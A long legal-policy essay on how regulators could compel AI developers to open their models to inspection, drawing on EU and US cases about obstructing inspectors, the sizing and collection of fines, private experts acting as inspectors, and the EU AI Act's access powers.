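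Michelin waited 18 months for its judgment, Red Bull almost 31 months, and the French supermarkets about six years. A company can ask for urgent measures in the meantime, but the General Court issued its order on Red Bull's request on 29 September 2023, the last day of the Commission's search in Brussels.

Court review after an inspection works reasonably well in competition cases because the Commission wants the documents as evidence, and judges can forbid it to use them. It would work much less well for an AI developer's model weights. If inspectors copied the weights and someone stole the copy, no judgment could undo the theft, so the case for asking a judge before the inspection is stronger for weights.

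A further weakness of Europe's system is that a company challenging an inspection decision cannot use that case to complain about how the inspectors behaved. It can raise their conduct when challenging a later final decision, sue over a refusal to treat documents as privileged, or claim damages. In the supermarket cases, the EU's courts held that these remedies were adequate taken together. But a company whose investigation ends without a final decision has fewer of them, which may fall short of what the Strasbourg court required in Delta Pekárny's case. The Strasbourg court cannot settle the matter directly, because the EU has not joined the Convention and companies cannot sue the Commission there.

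### The revision of the Regulation

The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, partly because the regulation's investigative tools date from the era of paper files (European Commission's *EU Antitrust procedural rules*). The Commission began evaluating the regulation in March 2022, consulted the public on possible changes between July and October 2025, and held a workshop that December (European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*).

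Participants discussed orders requiring companies to preserve particular data, and inspections that officials would conduct partly remotely. The law firm Noerr reports that supporters expect preservation orders to make investigations more efficient, while companies fear extra computing costs. Remote inspection could cut travel and disruption, but companies want clear safeguards for their trade secrets and their ability to defend themselves. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, also lists interviews and written requests based on search terms among the proposals for gathering evidence faster. It found that most respondents would accept broader powers only with stronger protection for privacy and privileged documents.

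A preservation order would be useful to an AI regulator because a developer can overwrite training logs and intermediate versions of a model long before inspectors arrive. Remote inspection would suit models better than visiting a server room, but the options under discussion concern finding evidence of anti-competitive conduct, and none would empower competition inspectors to test models.

The changes will take years, and the Commission's inspectors will keep working under the 2003 rules until member states adopt a new text. The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, send it to the European Parliament for consultation late in the year, and have member states agree it from 2027 (MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025)). In February 2026 its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, expected the analysis of options to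 last until September (Bonini (2026), in *Competition*), which left almost no room for delay.

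## Penalties for refusing, delaying or misleading inspectors

A company can frustrate an inspection even after letting the inspectors in. Its staff can hold back a file or give a false answer, and the inspectors may never notice. Lawyers call this obstruction, just as they do an open refusal, and legislatures punish it in five main ways:

- Contempt of court: a judge fines or jails someone who has disobeyed the court's order.
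- Criminal offences: a prosecutor charges a person or company, for example with lying to an inspector, and a conviction can mean prison.
- Fixed fines: a regulator or court imposes a sum up to a limit that is the same for every company.
- Turnover fines: the limit is a percentage of the company's sales, and some of these fines grow each day.
- Deemed violations: the law treats the refusal as if the company had broken the rule that the inspectors came to check.

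### Contempt of court

American judges use civil contempt to make someone obey an order and criminal contempt to punish past disobedience. A person jailed for civil contempt can leave by complying. A judge can also set a daily fine without a jury, because the company can stop it at any time by obeying. Large fines for past disobedience can require a criminal trial before a jury. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that Virginia could not collect $52 million in contempt fines from the mineworkers' union without such a trial.

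The judge chooses the size of a civil contempt fine, and it can rise quickly. In early 2023 Twitter delayed handing over data from Donald Trump's account after federal prosecutors obtained a warrant for it. The judge set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling each day after that, which would have totaled more than $800 million after two weeks. Twitter complied within three days and owed $350,000. The D.C. Circuit upheld the fine that July.

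The prosecutors already had a warrant when Twitter resisted them. An agency that starts without a court order may first have to litigate for years, as the FTC did against the salt producers.

### Crimes by individuals

Federal criminal law already covers obstruction of almost any agency, mainly through three sections of Title 18 of the US Code, so a new regulator would not need offences of its own.

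Section 1001 makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the federal government about something material to its work, with up to five years in prison. The statement need not be under oath, and the agency need not have any power to demand an answer. The section therefore probably already applies to the voluntary tests of AI models run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A developer can refuse to let CAISI test a model, but an employee who knowingly gives CAISI false results could go to prison.

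Section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a proceeding pending before an agency, and also carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. Courts have generally counted an investigation as a proceeding if the agency can issue subpoenas or take sworn testimony. This section may therefore not protect an evaluator without such powers.

Section 1519 carries up to twenty years in prison for destroying, falsifying or hiding records to obstruct a federal matter. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. It applies even before an investigation opens, if the person expects one. It also covers any "tangible object", but the lead opinion in a 2015 Supreme Court case limited that phrase to objects that people use to record or preserve information. The Court threw out the conviction of a fisherman whose crew had dumped undersized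 fish that an officer had told him to keep. Training logs are plainly records, and an engineer who deleted a saved version of a model to keep inspectors from testing it would probably violate the law too, though no court seems to have considered the point.

Regulatory statutes often add lesser offences. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a required record faces up to six months in jail and a $10,000 fine. Anyone, including government staff, who tips off an employer about an inspection without authority faces up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Turning an inspector away is not in itself a crime under the Act, which fits the rule that an employer may insist on a warrant.

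Britain has no such rule for workplaces. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets inspectors enter at any reasonable time, and section 33 makes it an offence to obstruct them intentionally. Defying an inspector's requirement, or stopping someone else from answering an inspector's questions, is a more serious offence, punishable by up to two years in prison. In return, prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them. Employees of an AI developer would find it easier to talk under a rule like this than under American law, where they can refuse to give self-incriminating answers.

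### Fines that grow with the company

European competition law relies on fines against companies. Under Regulation 1/2003, as consolidated by EUR-Lex (2009), the European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its previous year's turnover for misleading answers, incomplete records, broken seals or refusal of an inspection ordered by Commission decision, even if the company was only negligent. The Commission can also impose a periodic penalty payment of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

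To impose a daily penalty, the Commission first adopts a decision setting the daily amount and the date from which it runs. After the company complies, the Commission fixes the total, which may be less than the daily amount multiplied by the number of days. The Regulation guarantees the company the right to be heard before the Commission fixes the total, but not before the first decision. The Commission normally has three years to punish obstruction, although further steps in its investigation can extend this to six, and time spent in court does not count. A company can challenge the amount in the EU courts, which may raise or lower it.

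These percentages replaced fixed limits that had become absurdly low. In 1987 Hoechst, one of the world's largest chemical companies, kept the Commission's inspectors out. The Commission could fine it no more than 1,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for each day of refusal, and it charged the maximum for 55 days, a total of 55,000 ECU.

The EU later set the same limits of 1% and 5% in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*.

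### What the Commission has punished

In May 2006 European Commission inspectors at the energy company E.ON in Munich could not finish in one day, so they locked the documents they had selected in a room and sealed the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears permanently when someone removes the seal. In January 2008 the Commission fined E.ON €38 million for the broken seal. E.ON lost its appeals in the General Court in 2010 and the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2012 (*E.ON Energie AG v Commission*).

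E.ON argued that the seal might have been defective. The judges held that a company must support such a claim with evidence, because otherwise the Commission could never rely on seals. They also noted that the fine was only 0.14% of E.ON's yearly turnover, and that E.ON could have been fined 10% if the Commission had proved a breach of competition law.

The Commission did not impose a higher fine on E.ON because it had never fined a company for a broken seal before, according to EUbusiness. Until then it had treated obstruction as a reason to raise the fine for the underlying breach. Two months earlier, it had raised Sony's fine for a professional videotape cartel by 30%, because one employee had refused to answer questions and another had shredded documents. This method fails if a company destroys so much evidence that the Commission cannot prove the cartel, because there is then no fine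 to raise.

A seal at the Paris headquarters of the water company Lyonnaise des Eaux was broken in April 2010, the day after inspectors attached it. The company admitted breaking it but said this was unintentional, according to Courthouse News. The European Commission fined the company and its parent, Suez Environnement, €8 million, taking their cooperation into account (*Commission fines Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux €8 million*, 2011).

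During a 2009 raid, two Czech energy companies, Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH) and EP Investment Advisors, failed to block a key person's e-mail account when the inspectors asked, and diverted other people's incoming messages (PYMNTS's *Czech energy companies’ obstruction of Commission investigation leads to €2.5 million fine*). For both failures the Commission fined them €2.5 million, and the General Court upheld the fine in 2014.

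In March 2023, after learning of the European Commission's inspection, a senior employee of the fragrance maker International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. Inspectors discovered the deletion while going through employees' phones. A company under inspection must cooperate actively and make all relevant information available, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024). The Commission fined IFF €15.9 million (*Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*, 2024), or 0.15% of its turnover (Willkie, 2024). It had halved the fine after IFF accepted responsibility (Law Society of Ireland, *Fine a warning on ‘dawn raid’ data deletions*, 2024) and helped to recover the messages.

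Companies can also mislead regulators outside inspections. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with Facebook accounts, and the Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that this was possible. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million, about half of the maximum (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*). The approval of the merger stood, which the European consumer organisation BEUC regretted (Agence Europe, *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*). Facebook had agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, so the fine added less than 1% to the price.

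In September 2025 the European Commission fined a company for an incomplete answer in an antitrust investigation for the first time. Eurofield, a maker of artificial turf, and its former parent Unanime Sport were fined a total of about €172,000 (Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025)). That total is after a 30% reduction, which the companies received for admitting liability and supplying the missing documents, according to White & Case's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request*. Italy's competition authority fined the airline Ryanair €1.3 million the same year, also over incomplete information.

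In the largest pending case, the Commission raided the Dublin offices of Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping platform, in December 2025 to look for evidence of foreign subsidies. On 31 July 2026 the Commission accused Temu of failing to explain how it runs its European business and which computer systems it uses, and of withholding particular records (European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection*). These findings are preliminary and the Commission has not imposed a fine. Temu (2026) said it had cooperated fully and complied with every request.

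The accusation against Temu is the closest to what an AI inspector might meet. To find the right evidence inside a large developer, an outsider needs to know which teams ran which tests and where they stored the results. A developer could give inspectors full access and still defeat the inspection by answering these questions vaguely.

### When a penalty deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a decision in which offenders compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. On this view, a penalty deters concealment only if the probability of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty is greater than the gain from concealing:

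*probability × penalty > gain*

Suppose two developers, one with a yearly turnover of €10 million and the other with €10 billion, have each run a safety test that went badly. A regulator asks both for the results. Handing them over would delay a product launch and cost each company 2% of its turnover. Each has a 50% chance of hiding the test without being caught.

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
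|---|---|---|
| Gain from hiding the test | €200,000 | €200 million |
| Expected penalty, fixed limit of €1 million | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Expected penalty, limit of 1% of turnover | €50,000 | €50 million |
| Expected penalty, limit of 10% of turnover | €500,000 | €500 million |

A fine at the fixed limit deters the smaller company but is almost nothing compared with the larger one's gain. The regulator could raise the limit to €1 billion, but would then have to trust officials and judges not to ruin small companies with it. A percentage limit avoids this problem because it grows at the same rate as the gain.

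But a percentage fine can be too low for every company. At 1% of turnover, both companies in the example profit from hiding the test. The fine has to exceed 4%, which is the 2% gain divided by the 50% chance of punishment. The European limit has the same weakness, which the judges in the Red Bull case noticed in the fines for false answers. Destroying evidence can also be profitable, because a company that expects a 10% fine for price-fixing would do better to shred the proof and pay 1%, even if it were certain to be caught. The Court of Justice compared E.ON's 0.14% fine with the possible 10% to show that it was not excessive, but the comparison is also a good argument that it was too small.

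The condition leaves out reputation, which matters more to some companies than the money. It also treats a company as one person. At IFF a single employee deleted the messages, and an employee who wants to keep a job may not care much about a fine the employer will pay. Regulation 1/2003 sets no fines for individual employees, a gap filled by criminal offences and rules aimed at managers. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its replies to information requests. If the company then commits an offence by ignoring a request, the manager can be prosecuted for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

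Open refusal is simpler to analyse because the regulator knows about it and will almost certainly punish it. The company compares the daily penalty with the daily value of holding out. The European maximum is 5% of average daily income, so a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion would pay about €2.7 million a day, or €58 million for three weeks. It would probably comply if the dispute were over a routine file, but it might prefer to pay if access could reveal a problem that would stop a major launch. Even at the maximum rate, daily penalties take 73 days to reach the 1% of annual turnover that the Commission can fine at once.

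### Taking away the gain from refusing

A legislature can also reduce what a company gains by refusing an inspection. Under a rule Congress added in 2012, US drug law deems every drug from a factory "adulterated" if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in. The law uses the same term for contaminated drugs.

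Suppose an FDA inspector asks for a drug laboratory's test records, and the manager leaves the inspector in a conference room for hours without them. The FDA's guidance gives this as an example of an unlawful delay, unless the company has a reasonable explanation. The company's tablets then count as adulterated, and the FDA does not have to prove that anything is wrong with them. Anyone who ships them to another state commits an offence. The FDA can ask a court to seize them, and it can refuse to let them be imported. Since 2017 a similar rule has covered medical devices.

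A factory that refuses an inspection is therefore no better off than one that fails it. The Commission has a milder tool in its foreign-subsidies cases. Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement* (2026) explains that if a company withholds information, the Commission can decide on the facts available to it, and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. Temu therefore risks a less favourable decision as well as a fine.

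Neither rule helps if the regulator never discovers the obstruction. A sales ban also harms customers, so a regulator may hesitate to use it. The FDA has let factories that failed inspections keep exporting particular drugs to the United States because patients would otherwise have gone without them. An AI regulator would face similar pressure if thousands of businesses had built their products on the model it wanted to ban. A sales ban works best before release, when nobody depends on the model yet.

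### Juries and the size of fines in the United States

Until 2024 many American agencies fined companies through their own hearings, without a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, used such a hearing to fine the hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees one in many civil cases. The majority reasoned that civil penalties punish people, which was historically the work of courts with juries, and that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud those courts had always tried. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

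On 4 June 2026 the Court showed that Congress could keep agency fines if it wrote the statute so that they were not binding. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile about $196 million in total over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, with Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting (U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-406* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fines were lawful because they did not bind anyone. A company can ignore an FCC fine without paying interest or any further penalty. The Justice Department then has five years to sue, and must prove the whole case to a jury as if the FCC had decided nothing.

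The carriers had complained that no company wants to defy its main regulator, so in practice they had to pay and give up a jury trial. The Court rejected this argument, partly because the statute explicitly promised a jury trial before the government could collect, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit*. An agency whose statute lacks that promise is in a weaker position.

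A fine that a company can ignore until a jury trial years later will not get an evaluator access to a model before its release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that some agencies could get authority to sue without waiting for the Justice Department. That would remove one source of delay, but the agency would still have to wait for the trial. An American regulator that needs urgent access would do better to ask a judge for an order and rely on contempt if the company disobeys.

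It is uncertain whether *Jarkesy* would require a jury for a penalty on a developer that refuses access. In 1977 the Supreme Court let an agency impose workplace-safety penalties without a jury, because Congress had created the duties and the common law had nothing like them. The Court distinguished that decision in *Jarkesy* but did not overrule it. A duty to open an AI model to testers also has no close historical parallel, so an agency might be able to punish refusal without a jury. Lying to testers looks much more like fraud, so a developer accused of it would have a stronger claim to a jury.

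American courts also limit the size of penalties. In 1998 the Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare on leaving the country, because losing all of it was grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. The Court's 1908 decision in *Ex parte Young* is more relevant to daily fines. Minnesota had set such heavy penalties for breaking its railway-rate laws that no railway could afford to test the laws in court, and the Court held this unconstitutional. A statute that fined an AI developer 5% of its daily turnover while the developer challenged an access order in good faith would be open to the same objection. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a judge suspend the fine during a serious challenge, though this would add delay.

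### Collecting from companies abroad

In 2025 Ofcom asked the American message board 4chan for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risk of illegal content. The maximum fine under the Online Safety Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so withholding the revenue figure makes it harder for Ofcom to set a fine. 4chan answered neither request, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Ofcom later confirmed that the daily penalty had run for the full 60 days and reached £6,000.

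4chan had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington that August (Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom's first enforcement of the Online Safety Act*). In March 2026 Ofcom imposed further fines for breaches of the Act's safety duties, including a lack of age checks (Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*). The new fines totalled £520,000, and 4chan refused to pay (Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*).

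An American court is unlikely to help Ofcom collect its fine from 4chan. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and American courts still generally follow that rule for fines. Ofcom can instead seek orders that make payment companies and advertisers withdraw their services or internet providers block the site, according to BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply*. These orders apply to firms that operate in Britain, so Ofcom does not need 4chan's cooperation.

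Fines work better against companies with assets or business in the country. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined the pornography provider Youngtek Solutions £100,000 for ignoring an information request and £500,000 for having no age checks. By then, the company had introduced age checks. The Commission has even more power over groups like IFF and Temu's owner, PDD. It addressed its IFF decision to the American parent as well as the French subsidiary, and it can enforce its fines through the national courts of any member state where the group has assets.

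Leading American AI developers are more like IFF than 4chan, because they have European offices and paying customers. But a British fine on a parent company in California could still go unpaid unless the law also let the regulator collect from its London subsidiary, which English law treats as a separate company.

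## Private experts acting as inspectors

Almost every inspector in these cases was a public official, but most AI evaluators work for non-profits or private firms. A company that has to admit a government inspector can still object to admitting anyone else.

An outside expert can get legal access in two ways. A regulator can send the expert to use the regulator's own power, so that refusing the expert has the same consequences as refusing an official. Or a law can give outsiders their own right of access, which they can use without a regulator sending them. American companies have challenged both in court.

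### The contractors at Stauffer's plants

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 gives a right of entry to "the Administrator" of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "or his authorized representative". State officials inspected the main sources of air pollution every year, and the EPA hired engineering firms to help it inspect about a tenth of them again to check the states' work.

On 27 March 1980 an EPA scientist arrived at Stauffer Chemical's phosphorus plant in Mount Pleasant, Tennessee, with a state official and two employees of the contractor PEDCo Environmental, who had recently inspected a similar Stauffer plant in Florida. The plant manager was happy to admit the officials, but according to the appeal judgment in *United States v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1982), reported in Environmental Law Reporter, he wanted the contractors to first sign an agreement protecting the company's secrets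 and shielding it from liability. The whole team left. Two weeks later much the same thing happened at a Stauffer plant in Wyoming, where the contractors came from GCA.

Stauffer had some reason to worry about its trade secrets. The company said that PEDCo also worked for its competitors, and the trial judge in Wyoming found that an inspector could learn some of the secrets just by looking at the equipment. AI developers could make the same complaint, because the few organisations that specialise in testing models work with several rival companies.

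A compromise seemed possible, since PEDCo employees had already signed such an agreement at a Stauffer plant in Montana. But Stauffer also asked to control which parts of the Tennessee plant the team saw and to get two weeks' notice of any inspection. PEDCo and the EPA refused. In each state, the EPA got a warrant that covered the contractors, but Stauffer still turned them away. In Wyoming it went to court the same day, and by late June 1980 it had an injunction against the use of contractors to inspect any of its plants in the state.

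Another company, Bunker Hill, kept a contractor out of its lead and zinc smelter in Idaho, again despite a warrant. The judges in Tennessee and Idaho both decided that contractors could carry out inspections, but both refused to hold the companies in contempt. The Tennessee judge thought Stauffer had legitimately believed that the law was on its side.

### Who is an "authorized representative"?

The Act does not define the term, and the appeals courts disagreed about it.

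In *Bunker Hill Company Lead and Zinc Smelter v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), the Ninth Circuit read the Clean Air Act's phrase "authorized representative" literally. The EPA had authorised the contractor, and the contractor represented the EPA. Congress had written "officers or employees" in the part of the Act on car factories, so it presumably meant something wider by "authorized representative". The judges also thought Bunker Hill's fear of leaks was speculative, because the EPA could bar a contractor that leaked secrets from future contracts, which were often worth millions of dollars.

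The Tenth Circuit's *In the Matter of Stauffer Chemical Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981) used the legislative history to reach the opposite conclusion. In 1970 a congressional committee had described the inspectors as government "personnel". Two years later Congress copied the wording into the Clean Water Act, and a Senate report on that law said the representatives "must be full time employees" of the EPA. The judges conceded that this was not "an open-and-shut matter".

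In 1982 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, agreed with the Tenth. It pointed out that Congress had added the word "representative" to a hazardous waste law in 1980 specifically to let contractors inspect, so Congress knew how to give them this power when it wanted to. The court also regarded carrying out a search warrant as traditionally the government's job. One of the three judges declined to interpret the Act, because the EPA had already lost this argument to Stauffer.

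The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case on that last point in January 1984. It held that the EPA could not argue the same question against the same company twice on virtually identical facts, a rule lawyers call collateral estoppel. The Court did not decide who counts as an authorized representative, and it left the EPA free to argue that question against other companies. The government had told the justices that the question affected thousands of businesses a year.

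The Ninth Circuit's reading seems more natural, but a court today might not follow all of its reasoning. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on deference to the EPA's interpretation, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Judges also give less weight to committee reports than they did in 1981, which weakens the argument for the opposite reading too.

After the ruling, the EPA told its staff in a 1984 memo not to use contractors for Clean Air Act inspections in the ten states of the Sixth and Tenth Circuits without permission from headquarters. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Use of Contractors to Conduct Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Inspections* (2012) found contractors again inspecting in Kansas, Kentucky and Tennessee. One regional official had never heard of the memo, and another knew about it but said that no company had objected.

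Doubt about an expert's legal status does little harm until a company uses it to refuse entry. Stauffer did, and kept the contractors out for almost four years, paying only its legal fees. An AI developer could do the same if an American regulator sent it a private evaluator under a similarly vague statute.

### Union organisers on the growers' land

California went further than the EPA and gave private people a right of entry. A 1975 regulation let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. At five o'clock one morning in October 2015, organisers with bullhorns entered Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry grower. Another grower, Fowler Packing, had blocked organisers that July. Both companies sued, arguing that the state had taken their property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

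The growers won by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the right to keep people out is a basic part of owning property. In his view, California had taken that right from the growers and given it to union organisers, so it had to pay, however short the visits were. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the state had only regulated the growers' right to exclude people, for about 4% of the year. He warned that the ruling could threaten ordinary inspections, such as those of food products and preschools.

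Roberts answered with exceptions, and two of them cover most inspections:

- A government search that complies with the Fourth Amendment takes nothing from the owner, who never had a right to keep out an official making a reasonable search.
- The government can make access a condition of a benefit such as a permit, licence or registration. The condition must be connected to the effects of the activity and roughly proportionate to them. Roberts thought reasonable health and safety inspections would pass easily, and listed inspections of pesticides, hydroelectric projects, medicines and nuclear material.

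In the majority's view, the organisers fitted neither exception because their visits were unrelated to any benefit the state gave the growers or any risk the growers posed to the public. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, argues that the decision fails by its own reasoning.

An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities in an AI model could point to a public risk much more easily than the organisers could. But the majority was describing government inspections. In *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), law professor Michael Harper suggests that Roberts may have meant to separate public officials from private parties with a role in a regulatory scheme. On that reading, a contractor sent by an agency is probably safe from a takings claim, but an evaluator with its own right of access is not.

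The licence exception is also of limited use for AI, because no federal law requires a developer to have a licence to release a model. Congress could require one, but a developer might then argue that selling its own software is an ordinary use of its property, which the Court has said the government may not "hold hostage" in exchange for constitutional rights.

Much of this would not matter if the evaluator only queried the model over the internet, because the automatic duty to pay applies to physical invasions. A court would more likely weigh the economic effect on the developer, its reasonable expectations and the kind of government action involved, and governments usually find that test easier to pass. A law that gave outsiders a copy of the weights would be riskier, because the Constitution also protects trade secrets as property.

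### Coming in with the inspector

Outsiders can also accompany an official. US workplace-safety law lets an employee representative walk round with the inspector. OSHA's *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process*, a rule published on 1 April 2024, made clear that this representative may be an outsider. The inspector must first decide that there is good cause to consider the outsider reasonably necessary to the inspection, for example because they know the hazards or speak the workers' language.

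The rule was due to take effect on 31 May 2024. Employers objected mainly that it would help unions. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned in *New OSHA Walkaround Rule Set for May 31* that the outsider need not represent a majority of the workforce, and advised employers to ask why a particular person was there. Representative Mary Miller tried to overturn the rule in Congress, with support from a road builders' association, according to ARTBA's *OSHA Can Assign Employee Inspection Reps Outside of the Company*. The rule survived, and under the second Trump administration the National Association of Manufacturers asked Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer to rescind it. Safety+Health's *Manufacturers association urges DOL to rescind one OSHA rule, reconsider another* reports that the association accepted that experts could come when reasonably necessary, but complained of outsiders with "tangential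 qualifications".

Even if the rule survives, it gives an outsider no power to start an inspection. The representative can only accompany an inspector who agrees to it. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator could add expertise to an official visit but could not initiate one.

### Auditors and researchers in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor and must answer its questions and give it access to all relevant data and premises.

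Because the platform is the auditor's client, the EU's Digital Services Act sets rules to keep the auditor independent. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the audited matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. An auditor who is refused access can't fine anyone. It can say in its report what it was unable to check, and the European Commission can then act against the platform, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

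Article 40 lets researchers study the risks that platforms create. For data that are not public, the process runs through a regulator:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and must show independence from commercial interests and an ability to keep the data safe.
2. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
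4. The regulator decides.

Researchers have been able to use this process since 29 October 2025. For publicly visible data, such as posts, Article 40 requires the platform to give qualifying researchers access without a request from a regulator.

The Commission found that X had not done this properly. Its terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, and it put unnecessary obstacles in the way of those who applied for access. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches, concerning its paid "verified" badges and its advertising archive. It was the first fine under the Act and came almost two years after the Commission opened its case.

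Researchers have also tried to enforce their right themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public posts before Germany's election. X contested the court's jurisdiction, and the case continued after the election.

### Britain's skilled persons

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British financial regulators can require a firm to provide a report by a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator sets the questions and either appoints the expert itself or approves the firm's choice. The firm pays in either case. In 2014, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority used skilled persons to examine how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers.

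Anyone who provides the firm with services related to the matter must also give the expert reasonable help, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce this. A similar duty for AI would apply to the cloud company whose computers run a developer's model. If the firm itself refuses to help, the regulator can report the firm to a court, which can punish it as if it were in contempt. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave Ofcom a similar power over online services, so Britain has already extended this approach from banks to technology companies.

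### Borrowed power and a right of one's own

| Outsider | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | To whom the company owes access | Who can act on a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA contractor | EPA | EPA | EPA | A court, at the EPA's request |
| OSHA third-party representative | Employees, if the inspector agrees | Not the employer | OSHA | A court, at OSHA's request |
| California union organiser, before 2021 | The union | The union | The union | State labour board |
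| Platform auditor (Article 37) | The platform | The platform | The auditor, under the Act | European Commission |
| Researcher, non-public data (Article 40) | The researcher applies and a regulator approves | The researcher's funders | The researcher, once the regulator requests it | Regulators |
| Researcher, public data (Article 40) | Nobody, if the researcher qualifies | The researcher's funders | The researcher | European Commission, and possibly a court at the researcher's request |
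| Skilled person (section 166) | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The firm | The regulator | A court, at the regulator's request |

Who chooses the expert probably matters more than who pays. A bank pays for a skilled person's report, but the regulator controls the questions and can reject an expert it does not trust. Under Article 37, a platform both pays and chooses its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The independent verification organizations that US bills would license to audit AI developers raise the same problem.

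A private expert acting for a regulator can rely on its warrants and penalties, and in America avoids most of the problems the union organisers faced. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. However, the expert can inspect only what the regulator chooses to inspect. If a British regulator had relied on private evaluators in September 2026 and then given in to the White House's request to hold off, the evaluators would have lost their access too.

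Experts with their own right of access don't depend on a regulator's willingness to send anyone, and they can usually publish what they find. But someone still has to punish refusals, and in X's case that took almost two years. Giving many outsiders a right of access is also much harder for an unreleased model than for public posts, because each additional person with access creates another opportunity for the model to be stolen. The EU made a similar judgment about platforms when it required researchers to persuade a regulator before getting data that isn't already public.

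## The European Union's power to demand access to AI models

A private expert working for a regulator can examine only what the regulator has the power to examine. The European Commission has had the power to examine AI models since 2 August 2026. This power comes from the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has imposed duties on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the EU market. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, dangers that could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

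Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office. National authorities may ask it to act (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. This includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

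### From a question to a recall

The Act, which the European Commission publishes online article by article, gives it four powers:

1. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The provider must answer by a deadline. A lawyer may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for mistakes.
2. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can request access to it for that purpose.
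3. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it.
4. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

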